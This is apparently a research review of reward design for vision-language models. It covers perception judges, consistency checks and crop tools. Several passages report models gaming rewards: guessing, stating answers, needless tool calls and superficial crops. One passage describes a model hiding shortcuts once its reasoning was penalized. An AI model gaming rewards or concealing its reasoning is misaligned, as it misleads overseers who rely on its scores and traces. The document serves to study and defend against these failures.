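Xia and colleagues anticipated this exploit. They instruct the language model that checks captions to look for answers, explanations or reasoning, and to reply "Hacking Sample" if it finds any. That reply matches no stored answer, so the caption earns no reward. But the filter is hard to apply when a question asks only for a visible value. Their good caption for the hospital chart includes the number 26, because an accurate description has to include it. The filter must either reject accurate captions like this one or accept some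 that merely state a guess.

Li and colleagues have no such filter. They prompt the model for a description "detailed enough that can lead to the correct answer", and the second-pass prompt sets no limits on what the description can contain. Their analysis of shortcuts doesn't count descriptions that state the answer.

That analysis measures the language shortcut rate, which is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly but Gemini 2.5 Flash fails to answer from the model's description alone. With the visual reward, the reported average fell from 10.4% to 9.4% for the 3B model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7B model. The unweighted average of the seven benchmark rates is 8.7% for the 7B model both with and without the reward, so the small improvement for that model depends on how the benchmarks are weighted.

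A description that states the answer would also lower this rate, because Gemini could copy the answer. The decrease at 3B could therefore come from better descriptions or from more descriptions that state the answer. A stronger check would be to ask about other visible facts that the answer depends on, such as the height of the 2015 bar, because the answer alone doesn't reveal them.

### Checking individual visual facts

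In *Perception-R1*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) check facts of this kind. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the training problems in Geometry3K and kept the 1,442 solutions with correct answers. A text-only model then extracted short visual facts from each solution, such as "GE = 10". They inspected 100 samples by hand and found no perception errors in 96 of them.

During training, a text-only judge, Qwen2.5-32B, checks which of these facts appear in each response, and the visual reward is the share it finds. The total reward adds this share, multiplied by a weight γ, to the answer and format rewards. It also includes a penalty for repetition, because the visual reward on its own made responses more repetitive.

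They had first tested whether rewarding only the final answer improves perception. Annotators read Qwen2.5-VL-7B's solutions to 50 geometry problems and marked any visual error that mattered to the solution. After GRPO, correct answers rose from 30 to 38, but solutions with correct perception rose only from 22 to 24. Correct answers whose solutions contained such an error rose from 11 to 15. On another mathematics benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also found that GRPO reduced reasoning errors but left perception errors almost unchanged.

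This conflicts with the finding in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* that reinforcement learning mainly improves perception. Fifty problems are too few to rule out a moderate improvement. On the same 50 problems, the model trained with the visual reward corrected its perception on 10 and got worse on 2, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.04).

Across eight benchmarks, the full recipe averaged 53.0%, compared with 50.6% for GRPO. Removing the visual reward but keeping the repetition penalty gave 51.7%, so nearly half of the gain came from the penalty. The average stayed between 52.5% and 53.0% for values of γ, the visual reward's weight, from 0.1 to 0.9. Xiao and colleagues attribute this stability to GRPO's normalization. If five responses all have correct answers and only one contains the visual facts, that response gets an advantage of +2.0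 whether γ is 0.1 or 0.9.

The visual reward, like recall in object detection, doesn't subtract points for false entries, so a model could in principle raise its score by listing many plausible lengths and angles. A penalty for repeated text would not catch a long list of different guesses.

### Bonus or gate

Xiao and colleagues' reward is a bonus, because correct visual facts add to whatever the answer earns. A gate instead withholds the answer reward unless the visual facts are right. This table assumes an answer reward of 1 and a bonus of 0.5. Its last column gives the number of responses of each kind among the 50 geometry solutions after answer-only training:

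| Answer | Perception | Answer reward only | With bonus | With strict gate | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 23 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

All 15 correct answers with faulty perception still earn a reward under the bonus, but none do under the strict gate. This also changes the advantages. For example, if one of five responses is right with correct perception, one is right with wrong perception, and three are wrong on both, the answer reward alone gives both correct answers an advantage of +1.22. The bonus gives +1.58 to the one with correct perception and +0.79 to the one with wrong perception, so training still strengthens the second response. The gate gives them +2.0 and −0.5, so training weakens it.

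However, the gate gives no reward to a response that reads the diagram correctly but makes an arithmetic mistake, and when no response passes the check, the model learns nothing from the question. Errors in the check itself also matter more with a gate than with a bonus. If the judge misses a correct fact because of unusual wording, a bonus shrinks slightly, but a strict gate can remove the whole reward.

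Zhang and colleagues' method, PEARL, uses a softer gate. For each training problem, GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of simple visual questions with short answers that a program can check. The authors prefer this to scoring whole captions because caption scores depend on phrasing and length. The policy answers the checklist five times, separately from its attempts at the main problem, and the program averages the results into a perception score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0, training skips the main problem. Otherwise, it multiplies each advantage on the main problem by the smaller of the perception score and 0.5. Training also rewards correct checklist answers directly, with a weight of 0.1.

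PEARL's gate reduces learning from images that the model generally reads badly. A problem with a perception score of 0.05 has a tenth of the influence of one that scores 0.5 or more. But the gate applies the same multiplier to every response to a problem, so the careful response and the lucky one in the five-response example would still get equal advantages.

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Zhang and colleagues added the parts one at a time and measured the average over six benchmarks:

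| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.2% |
| Plus reward for checklist answers | 45.8% |
| Plus filtering of uninformative questions, no KL penalty | 46.7% |
| Plus gate | 47.9% |

The gate therefore added 1.2 points to a recipe that already rewarded perception. The gate seems to do little by itself, since the average was only 44.8% when the weight on checklist answers was set to zero. The combination also helped a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which fell from 62.0% to 61.1% under GRPO but rose to 63.5% with PEARL. However, training cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, which often truncated this model's reasoning and may explain why GRPO made it worse.

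The gate is weaker if a model can answer its questions without the image. In one example question from the prompt for GPT-4.1, the model must name the point where the diagonals of a rhombus meet. The answer is O, the usual label for that point in geometry books, so a model could often guess it without the figure. The prompt also allows yes-or-no questions as a last resort. A model that guessed on a checklist made only of those would get a perception score of about 0.5, enough for the full multiplier. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the model does on the checklists without images. A developer could measure this with the visual-necessity audit that Ye and colleagues used for training questions.

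A longer checklist based on detailed image descriptions lowered the average from 47.9% to 45.5%, perhaps because many of its questions were about details that weren't needed to solve the problem.

### When the judge looks at the image

A vision-language model can grade each response directly against the image, which avoids the work of writing visual facts or checklists in advance. Xiao and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which scored each response from 0 to 1 for agreement with the image. The visual reward rose quickly and leveled off near step 100. After that, the answer reward stayed below that of the run with written facts. The final model averaged 51.0% over the eight benchmarks, compared with 53.0% for the model trained with a text-only judge of the same size.

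A weak 7B text-only judge also caused the visual reward to level off early and left the trained model scoring below the untrained one on MathVerse (46.1% against 47.4%) and MathVision (24.2% against 25.1%).

Random errors were less harmful. When Xiao and colleagues randomly reversed 20% of the 32B judge's decisions, the average fell only to 51.5%. They call the method robust because this still beats GRPO's 50.6%. But the repetition penalty alone gave 51.7%, so the noisy visual reward may have added nothing, though it avoided the losses that came with the weak judge.

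When 20% of the judge's decisions are reversed at random, a fact that it would accept receives an average reward of 0.8, and one that it would reject receives 0.2. The gap is smaller than without the reversals, but accurate responses still earn more, and the policy can't learn to trigger a random error. If the judge always accepts a certain kind of false description, however, the policy can learn to produce it.

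*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) trained controllers for simulated robot arms, with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B as the only source of reward. At the end of each attempt, Qwen3-VL-8B judged from the video whether the robot had completed the task. On a task that required fitting a nut onto a peg, the predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never succeeded in any of five runs. Qwen3-VL-8B often classified the task as complete too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut.

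For a second task, putting a can in its place, Gumbsch and colleagues measured the judge's errors on clips cut from three demonstrations. The judge accepted every completed attempt and 26.1% of the unfinished ones. If a robot completes the task in 10% of its attempts, the judge rewards all of those and 26.1% of the other 90%, so 70% of its rewards go to failures. The 26.1% rate will rise during training, because the policy will favor whichever failures the judge accepts.

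Their solution, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instructions before training starts. A second vision-language model looks at the judge's mistakes on the demonstration clips and proposes clearer wording, such as a description of the nut or a precise condition for success. The program keeps a new version if it raises

score = true-negative rate + 0.01 × true-positive rate

The true-negative rate is the share of unfinished attempts the judge rejects, and the true-positive rate is the share of completed attempts it accepts. The small weight makes avoiding false positives far more important. On the can task, the false-positive rate fell from 26.1% to 0%, and the true-positive rate fell from 100% to 68.8%.

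The tradeoff was worthwhile because success still earns more reward than failure, although missing 31% of successes slows learning. Robots trained with the new instructions did better across the simulated tasks, by up to 40 percentage points. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the new instructions worked about as well as a hand-written test of success.

### What to measure before using a judge

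A trainer needs the judge's false-positive and true-positive rates separately, measured against human labels, because a single accuracy figure does not show which kind of error the judge makes. The false-positive rate shows how often the judge would reward a bad response. The true-positive rate is needed to detect a judge that rejects everything. Such a judge would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01 on Gumbsch and colleagues' objective, but the policy would learn nothing from it.

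The labeled set should contain plausible failures. For robots, these are unfinished attempts. For image questions, they include correct answers with one false visual fact, descriptions that only state an answer, and long lists of guesses. A separate false-positive rate for each kind of failure is more useful than an average. If a judge accepts half of the descriptions that only state an answer, and these make up a tenth of the failures, they add 5 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate. But a policy that learns to write only such descriptions will be rewarded half the time.

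The measured false-positive rate is also less certain when there are few labels. If a judge accepts none of 100 independent failures, its true false-positive rate could still be about 3%. Clips from the same demonstration are not independent, so a rate of zero on clips from three demonstrations is weaker evidence than the number of clips suggests.

A trainer can also test whether the judge uses the image by keeping the response and swapping in a picture that makes it false. If the judge still approves, it is relying on the text. Finally, the trainer can sample many responses to each question and have people separately check the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning will make such responses more common, so errors among them matter more than errors among typical responses. Repeating this check after a short trial run would also catch failures that the untrained policy rarely produces.

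## Checking that the written reasoning supports the answer

A model can describe an image in detail and then give an answer that contradicts its description. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model counting curtains in a photograph. In its reasoning trace, the model counted one curtain and concluded that the answer was one. It then chose the option for two, which was the correct answer.

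A model's answer can contradict its written reasoning, or trace, because the model still has the image and the question in its context when it writes the answer. It can copy the trace's conclusion or work out the answer again from the image. A reward based only on the answer doesn't distinguish between the two, and it can even favor contradictions. Suppose that on two-option questions the trace reaches the right conclusion 70% of the time, while answering directly from the image is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Ignoring the trace then earns more reward than copying it, so training favors ignoring it. A model that does so will contradict its trace on 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 38%, of the questions.

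Reasoning-answer consistency, the agreement between the trace's conclusion and the final answer, does not prove that the trace led to the answer. A model might pick 2019 because it is the last year in the question, then write a trace that concludes with 2019. Zhao and colleagues use the word "faithfulness" but state that they measure only consistency, not the model's internal process. To find out whether the trace affects the answer, researchers have to change the trace and see whether the answer changes.

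### Suppressing or misleading the reasoning

Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Apple, did this with five models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. One of them, ViGoRL-Spatial, is Sarch and colleagues' model, which cites image coordinates as it reasons. The main tests were five sets of questions about counting, positions and distances. The researchers changed the input in three ways:

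- To suppress the reasoning, they filled the trace with a stock sentence and made the model answer immediately.
- To give the reasoning a false start, they began the trace with a wrong statement, such as that the lamp is not above the table, and let the model continue.
- To mislead the model from outside the trace, they put a false caption of the same kind before the question.

Suppressing the reasoning made little difference. These are averages over the five sets:

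| Model | Normal reasoning | Reasoning suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Video-R1 | 68.7% | 68.4% |
| Vision-R1 | 69.2% | 68.6% |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | 71.3% | 73.5% |
| SpaceR | 71.6% | 72.3% |
| VLAA-Thinker | 72.3% | 72.5% |

The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 72.4%, and none of the five models beat that with normal reasoning. ViGoRL-Spatial scored higher on every set when its reasoning was suppressed. The largest gains from suppressing reasoning, 6.2 points for SpaceR and 5.2 for ViGoRL-Spatial, came on questions that need at least two reasoning steps, although that set has only about 310 questions. The effects were more mixed on a harder set of real-world photographs, where suppressing reasoning lowered VLAA-Thinker's score by 6.4 points and raised Vision-R1's by 4.2.

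False starts and false captions did more damage. Zhao and colleagues plot most of these accuracies without printing them, but they give exact figures for a separate task, in which the model draws a box around a described object. The false text put the object on the wrong side of the image. This table shows how much of their average overlap (IoU) with the true box the models lost:

| Model | False caption | False start |
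|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | not tested |
| VLAA-Thinker | 6% | 22% |
| Vision-R1 | 13% | 11% |
| SpaceR | 39% | 80% |
| Video-R1 | 52% | 19% |

With the false caption, Video-R1's boxes moved in the suggested direction 70% of the time, so it was often following the text. SpaceR lost most of its overlap with the false start, but its boxes moved in the suggested direction only 45% of the time, so some of the loss may have another cause, such as badly formed answers. Three of the four trained models were more easily misled by captions than the original Qwen model, but extra training doesn't always have this effect. InternVL3-8B lost 20% with a false caption, while a version its developers had fine-tuned for spatial reasoning lost only 2%.

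The content of the added text seems to cause the damage. A neutral caption, "This is an image", left accuracy on the main tests almost unchanged, and correct captions raised it. Warning the models that the caption might be wrong helped after a false caption but lowered accuracy after a correct one, so they were not checking either caption carefully against the image. Adding an "I'm not sure" option did not help much, and the models rarely chose it.

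The multiple-choice tests also show which models depend on the trace. Zhao and colleagues measured how well the probability a model normally assigns to the right option predicts whether it will still answer correctly after a false start. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.95 for SpaceR, 0.88 for Video-R1 and 0.81 for ViGoRL-Spatial, but only 0.64 for Vision-R1 and 0.61 for VLAA-Thinker. The first three mostly give the same answer they would have given without the false start. The *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* compares them to "stubborn experts". The other two more often follow the false start to a wrong answer. SpaceR's large loss on the box task suggests that this resistance depends on the kind of answer required.

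### How often the trace and the answer disagree

To measure consistency, Zhao and colleagues gave a text-only judge, Qwen3-32B, the question, the trace and the answer, and asked whether the trace's final conclusion matched the answer. A trace could therefore change conclusions partway through and still count as consistent. Two other judge models agreed with Qwen3-32B on 89% to 94% of responses, depending on the question set.

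Eight people also checked 600 responses from SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial, with three people reading each response. All three agreed on 92%. By majority vote, 70.8% of the responses were consistent, compared with 65.3% according to the judge. A third of the responses came from normal prompts and the rest from false starts, half of which included a hint to reconsider ("but I think"), so the 29% contradiction rate is not what to expect in ordinary use.

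The judge approved 8 of the 175 responses that people labeled inconsistent, a false-positive rate of 4.6%. It approved 384 of the 425 that people labeled consistent, a true-positive rate of 90.4%. A trainer could start with a judge this accurate, but neither model had trained against the judge, and its false-positive rate could rise if one did.

The models that best resisted false starts also contradicted themselves most, even on normal prompts. In one case, the false start placed some yellow apples at the top of the picture. SpaceR continued the trace, concluded that the apples were at the top, and then correctly answered "bottom right". Ignoring a false trace helps accuracy but leaves the reader with an explanation that supports a different answer. A better response corrects the error in writing, as Vision-R1 did when it checked and reversed a false start on a question about a boat and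 some potted plants.

Consistency alone can also be misleading. When the model was given false captions, most of its wrong answers agreed with their traces because both followed the caption. The judge isn't given the image, so it approves a false description if the answer matches it. It also doesn't measure whether a trace is informative, so the one-line traces that Xia and colleagues found after ordinary GRPO would pass easily.

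### The same failures in closed models

Zhao and colleagues ran the tests on four models whose weights are not public: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These lost less accuracy, and their traces matched their answers more often, but they still made the same kinds of mistakes. In one test, a picture of four bananas had a caption stating that it contained none. In its trace, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four, identified the conflict, and treated the question as a logic puzzle about the caption. It then answered zero, which was fully consistent with the trace.

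The comparison with open models is not exact. The researchers couldn't write the first words of a closed model's reasoning, so they told the model in the prompt to begin with the false statement. They also left out runs that returned no answer. These models can reason privately before writing the visible trace, so the trace may partly describe a decision already made, which would make it more consistent. All four are older than the leading closed models of late 2026.

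### Accuracy rises while consistency falls

To see how training affects consistency, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on 32,000 spatial questions and 15,000 counting questions. A correctly formatted response earned a reward of 0.1, or 1 if the answer was also right. They sampled eight responses per question and used no KL penalty. Other runs added 2,100 geometry problems, which improved accuracy on most of the spatial tests.

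Accuracy rose during training, but consistency generally fell, even on normal prompts. Jeddi and colleagues saw the same pattern late in their jigsaw training. The results appear as curves rather than printed values, and they sometimes varied more between random seeds than between training sets, so the general decline is better supported than any ranking of the runs.

One set of runs also included misleading text. For the spatial and counting questions, the program added a correct caption, a false caption, a correct start or a false start, each with a probability of 10%, and left the other 60% of questions unchanged. Some of the added text had to be correct, because otherwise the model could have learned to reject all of it without checking the image.

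With this mixture, accuracy after false captions came close to normal accuracy. The model often ignored the caption and wrote its own description of the scene before answering. Accuracy improved less after false starts, perhaps because models strongly tend to continue reasoning they seem to have begun. Consistency still declined, as expected, because a model that ignores a false start and answers correctly earns full credit even if it doesn't correct the trace.

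### How a consistency reward can teach copying

Zhao and colleagues then added a gate like those used for visual evidence, giving credit for a correct answer only if Qwen3 judged that the trace supported it. This kept traces consistent with answers, and on normal prompts it generally increased the share of responses that were both correct and consistent. However, the models became more likely to follow misleading text.

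Combining the gate with the added captions and starts made training unstable, and some runs collapsed. Zhao and colleagues suspect the combination gave too much reward for following correct captions and starts. An example with invented rates shows how this could happen. Suppose a model that studies the image answers correctly 60% of the time, and its trace supports 80% of those correct answers.

1. The program adds a caption, which is equally likely to be true or false. A model that copies it into both the trace and the answer is always consistent and is right half the time, so copying earns an average of 0.50.
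2. Without the gate, studying the image earns 0.60. Training favors looking.
3. With the gate, correct answers that contradict their traces earn nothing. Studying the image now earns 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, while copying still earns 0.50. Training starts to favor copying.
4. Once nearly every response copies the caption, all eight responses to a question get the same reward. They all succeed if the caption is true and all fail if it is false. Every advantage is zero in both cases, so false captions no longer teach the model to look.

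The policy still earns reward for looking at the image on questions without added text, so it can learn to study the image only when there is no text to copy. False starts add to the problem because, under the gate, a model that begins with a false statement must correct it in writing to earn any reward, and the original model rarely does this.

Two examples fit this account. In one, a false caption described celery sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates. The model trained with both the gate and the added text repeated the caption and answered "celery sticks", while the model trained with the added text alone described the scene again and correctly answered "carrot sticks". In the other, the reasoning started from a false statement that one person was to the right of another. The question required a yes or no answer, but the model trained with both wrote a single line of reasoning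 and answered "right".

The judge may also have encouraged short traces. Under its evaluation instructions, an empty trace counts as consistent. If training used the same instructions, the model could have reliably passed the consistency check by skipping the reasoning.

A smaller reward for consistency might avoid the collapse. Suppose the answer reward stays at 1 and consistency adds a bonus b, whether or not the answer is right. If 80% of all responses that study the image are consistent, looking earns 0.60 + 0.8b and copying earns 0.50 + b, so looking earns more as long as b is below 0.5. Zhao and colleagues did not test this. With any reward, a trainer can watch for copying by tracking accuracy separately on questions with true and false captions. A widening gap means the model is relying more on the text.

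### Penalizing what the trace reveals

Any reward or penalty on the written reasoning also changes what the model writes there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

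The same risk applies to visual models, although this test did not involve visual reasoning and a penalty for shortcuts differs from a reward for consistency. A model that guesses 2019 from the wording of the question can satisfy a consistency judge by inventing a bar chart reading that leads to 2019. That would remove the contradiction that might have revealed the guess. Blind tests and swapped images would still expose the guess, because they don't depend on what the model writes.

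### Losing track of the image in long traces

A trace can support its answer and still be wrong because the model misread the image along the way. Tian, Zou and colleagues argue in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) that such errors become more likely as the trace gets longer, a problem they call visual forgetting.

Three reasoning models were stopped partway through their traces and made to answer at once. Accuracy rose with the early reasoning, then leveled off or fell. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than 2 points below its peak. GPT-5 classified 55% of Vision-R1's errors as perception errors and 33% as logic errors. About a third of the perception errors were "recoverable", meaning the model would have answered correctly if stopped earlier.

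That last figure overstates the harm because the model gets several chances to be right, so the figure includes lucky guesses. Stopping at a single fixed point recovered between 4.5% and 8.8% of errors. It would also make some answers wrong that were right with the full trace, and the recovery rate does not count those.

Tian and colleagues also measured the share of the model's attention that went to the image tokens as it wrote. In a randomly chosen example, this share fell almost to zero. Some decline is automatic, because attention is also spread over each new text token. If a model spread its attention evenly over 600 image tokens and 100 text tokens, the image would get 86%. After 250 more text tokens, it would get 63%. The observed fall was steeper, but low attention doesn't prove that the model has lost the information it needs.

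Two other tests are more convincing. In one, showing the image again at four places in the trace raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points. In the other, the researchers interrupted Qwen2.5-VL-7B to ask whether simple statements about the image were true, and its accuracy fell toward 50%, the level of guessing, as the trace went on.

Their training method, VAPO, turns these interruptions into a reward:

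1. GPT-5 writes 20 short claims about each training image, half true and half false, without seeing the question.
2. The policy writes its responses as usual. The program then cuts each trace at 20 random points, adds a claim at each cut, and asks the policy for a yes or no.
3. The perception score is the weighted share of correct replies. A reply at position a in a trace of length T has weight exp(1.5a/T), so one at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start.
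4. If the final answer is correct, the response earns an extra 0.1 times the perception score. If it is wrong, it earns nothing extra.

The condition in the last step is meant to stop the model from protecting its perception score by writing very short traces. In a smaller experiment, gradually removing the condition lowered average accuracy only from 52.5% to 52.3%, so there is no clear sign that the model would have used this exploit.

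The extra reward matters most when all the responses to a question are correct. They then get the same answer reward, so their advantages depend largely on the perception scores. When some responses are correct and others are wrong, the advantages depend mostly on the difference in answer reward.

On the same training data, the 7B model averaged 55.9% over ten benchmarks with VAPO, compared with 51.5% with GRPO. VAPO added about half an hour to a run of nearly 19 hours. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B, VAPO scored 68.8% on six benchmarks, against 64.9% for GRPO.

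Smaller runs on 5,000 questions tested whether the visual content of the claims matters:

| Training | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.0% |
| VAPO, claims that don't depend on visual details | 49.8% |
| VAPO, claims related to the question | 50.6% |
| VAPO, standard claims | 52.5% |

Claims related to the question probably helped less because the model could judge some of them from its own trace. Using the claims as ordinary extra training questions raised the GRPO average only to 49.3%, while VAPO with the same five claims per image reached 51.0%. The gain therefore seems to come from checking perception during the reasoning. But VAPO tests only whether the model can still answer questions about the image, not whether the claims in the trace are true or support the final answer.

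Tian and colleagues also tried directly rewarding attention to the image. This averaged 51.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for GRPO and 56.0% for VAPO. A policy can direct more attention to the image tokens without using them better, so the share of attention is a poor reward even if it is a useful warning sign.

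## Rewarding crop, zoom and code tools

Tian and colleagues found that showing a model the image again partway through its reasoning can raise its accuracy. A zoom tool lets the model choose when and where to look again. OpenAI's o3 popularized this approach, known as "thinking with images", in 2025, and several groups have since used reinforcement learning to train open models to do it. Developers can now reward tool calls as well as answers, which gives models new ways to exploit the reward.

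### A rollout with a crop

Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, give an example in which the question asks for the color of some slippers on a boat. The photograph is 2,251 pixels wide and 1,500 high. The rollout has three stages:

1. The model writes that the slippers are small and near the center of the boat. It then writes a short Python program that cuts out a region of 200 by 100 pixels and doubles its width and height.
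2. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment for running code, executes the program and returns the enlarged crop. The vision encoder converts the crop into tokens, which follow everything already in the model's context.
3. The model continues from there. It writes that the slippers are blue and gives its answer, though it could also have requested another crop.

Other models write only the coordinates of a box, and a fixed tool crops the image. In either case, the returned crop serves only as input, and training adjusts the probabilities of the tokens that the policy wrote, including the tool call.

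At 28 by 28 pixels per visual token, the slippers' region takes up about 26 tokens in the original photograph and 102 in the enlarged crop. Cropping matters more when the image is too large to process at full resolution. A model that accepts at most 10,240 visual tokens, or about 8 million pixels, has to shrink a photograph of 7,680 by 4,992 pixels to about a fifth of its pixels. An object 64 pixels wide then shrinks to about 29 pixels, roughly the width of one token. A crop from the original file restores the lost detail.

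### Bonuses for calling the tool

Tool use often disappears early in training. When Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of tool use, it was correct less often when it wrote code than when it answered directly, and it soon stopped writing code. Developers add bonuses for tool calls to prevent this.

DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, both trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, give different bonuses for tool use, neither of which depends on what the crop shows. DeepEyes gives extra reward to a response that calls the tool and answers correctly. Pixel Reasoner gives a "curiosity" bonus for using a visual operation and a penalty for using too many. The bonus shrinks as more of the responses to a question use an operation.

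Even a small bonus can have a large effect on easy questions. Suppose all five responses to a question are correct, and two of them earn a bonus of 0.5 for calling the tool. GRPO gives those two an advantage of +1.22 and the others −0.82, the same advantages as if the first two had been right and the others wrong. A much smaller bonus would give the same advantages, as with the reward for visual facts. The bonus therefore trains the model to zoom even on questions it can already answer without zooming.

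A model can also crop the wrong region and still answer correctly, because the full image remains in its context. Hou and colleagues measured this on V*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small objects in large photographs. They gave GPT-4o each crop and its question, and asked whether the crop clearly showed any object the question mentioned. At least one crop passed in 57% of DeepEyes' correct responses and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's. The test is lenient, since a crop passes even if it shows only one of two objects in the question.

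Thyme, another model that writes code, called a visual tool in fewer than 10% of its rollouts. It often reasoned as if it had a cropped image when it hadn't run the crop.

### Exploits of more detailed tool rewards

In *Thinking with Programming Vision*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained CodeVision, a model that writes code to rotate, flip and crop images. Each training question came with a list of required tools. The model received a one-time bonus for each required rotation or flip. For a required crop, its reward was the increase in overlap (IoU) with the target region over its best earlier crop.

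They observed three exploits:

- The model kept cropping to raise its overlap slightly after it already had the answer.
- It rotated images that were already upright.
- It tried rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees in turn, so that one of them would earn the bonus.

A model can exploit the crop rule by refining a crop that was already enough to answer the question. If three crops have overlaps of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55, the model earns 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.05, or 0.55 in total. Repeating a crop earns nothing, but every refinement adds reward. In one example of needless rotation, the model turned an image upright, kept transforming it until it was wrong again, and failed the task.

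Guo and colleagues added three penalties of 0.5 each: for using more than one tool turn beyond the required number, for reaching a correct answer by relying on a crop with an overlap below 0.1, and for rotating or flipping an image when the question requires no tool. The 7B model scored 83.7% on V* with the penalties and 71.2% without them, which is about the same as its score before reinforcement learning (71.7%).

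The penalties allow some guessing. A question that requires one rotation allows two tool turns without a penalty, so a model that can't tell which of three rotations is needed can try two and earn the bonus two thirds of the time. The method also needs a list of required tools for every question. Guo and colleagues could supply this list because they had rotated and flipped the images themselves, but ordinary photographs have no such list.

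Models can learn needless tool use by imitating examples in supervised training, then carry the habit into reinforcement learning. *S1-VL* (ScienceOne AI, 2026) criticizes rewards that encourage tool calls on every question, but it also reports that the example traces used for supervised training often contain redundant operations and uninformative crops.

### Replacing every crop

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) intervened in the rollouts of six models to test whether crops affect their answers, since high accuracy and frequent tool calls don't establish this. They first compared each model's normal accuracy with its accuracy when it had to answer without tools. They then let the models call their tools but replaced each requested crop with a random one of the same shape from elsewhere in the image. Each model could make up to 12 calls.

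These are the results on V*:

| Model | Direct answer | Real crops | Random crops | Calls per question, real crops | Calls per question, random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 | 6.5 |
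| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 | 9.1 |

DeepEyes called its tool about once per question, yet neither removing the tool nor replacing its crops with random ones lowered its accuracy. This is strong evidence that its crops contributed little on V*. Thyme's accuracy also barely changed, but it made only one call for every ten questions, so there were few crops to replace.

Mini-o3, a model trained to search an image over many turns, lost 64 points of accuracy. It often detected that the crop didn't match its request and tried again, and 84.8% of its rollouts reached the call limit. Rollouts that reached the limit without an answer counted as wrong. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at the limit, Mini-o3's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 36.6%, still 51 points below normal. Forcing an answer raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 30.4% to 73.0%, so running out of calls explains most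 of that model's loss but only a fifth of Mini-o3's.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining loss reflects missing visual evidence, though they allow for other causes. Missing evidence alone is unlikely to explain it, because Mini-o3 answered 82.3% of the questions correctly with no crops, so its real crops added only about 5 points. Most of the 51-point loss probably comes from the misleading crops and the long series of retries. Qwen3-VL-8B's results support this, since its accuracy fell only to 61.8% with black images, compared with 30.4% with random crops. In one example, it treated the black image as a technical fault and answered from the original photograph.

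A large drop in accuracy with random crops therefore shows that a model responds to its crops, but not how much the real crops help. The comparison with direct answers measures this benefit better. The benefit also depends on the questions. Tools raised Mini-o3's accuracy by 21 points on VisualProbe, a harder visual search benchmark, but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's by almost 4 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a broader set of high-resolution images.

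### Visual Evidence Gain

To isolate a single crop, Wang and colleagues kept the reasoning and the tool call fixed and changed only the returned image. At each point of interest, they appended the marker that introduces an answer and read the probabilities of the multiple-choice options. The probability gap is

g = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)

They measured g before the call, after the real crop, and after a random crop, averaging over three random crops. The Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is

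VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before)

The g_before terms cancel, so VEG is the gap after the real crop minus the gap after a random one. For DeepEyes on V*, the gap rose by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one. The difference is 0.053, so a random crop produced about 87% of the apparent benefit of a real one.

| Model | Rise with real crop | Rise with random crop | VEG | Calls with a gap already above 0.95 |
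|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 37% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 64% |

(The VEG column uses unrounded values.)

Wang and colleagues attribute the rise with random crops to the tool call itself, which may make the model more confident in an answer it already favored. Some of the rise may come from the measurement, because the first reading is taken by forcing the model to answer when it was about to call a tool.

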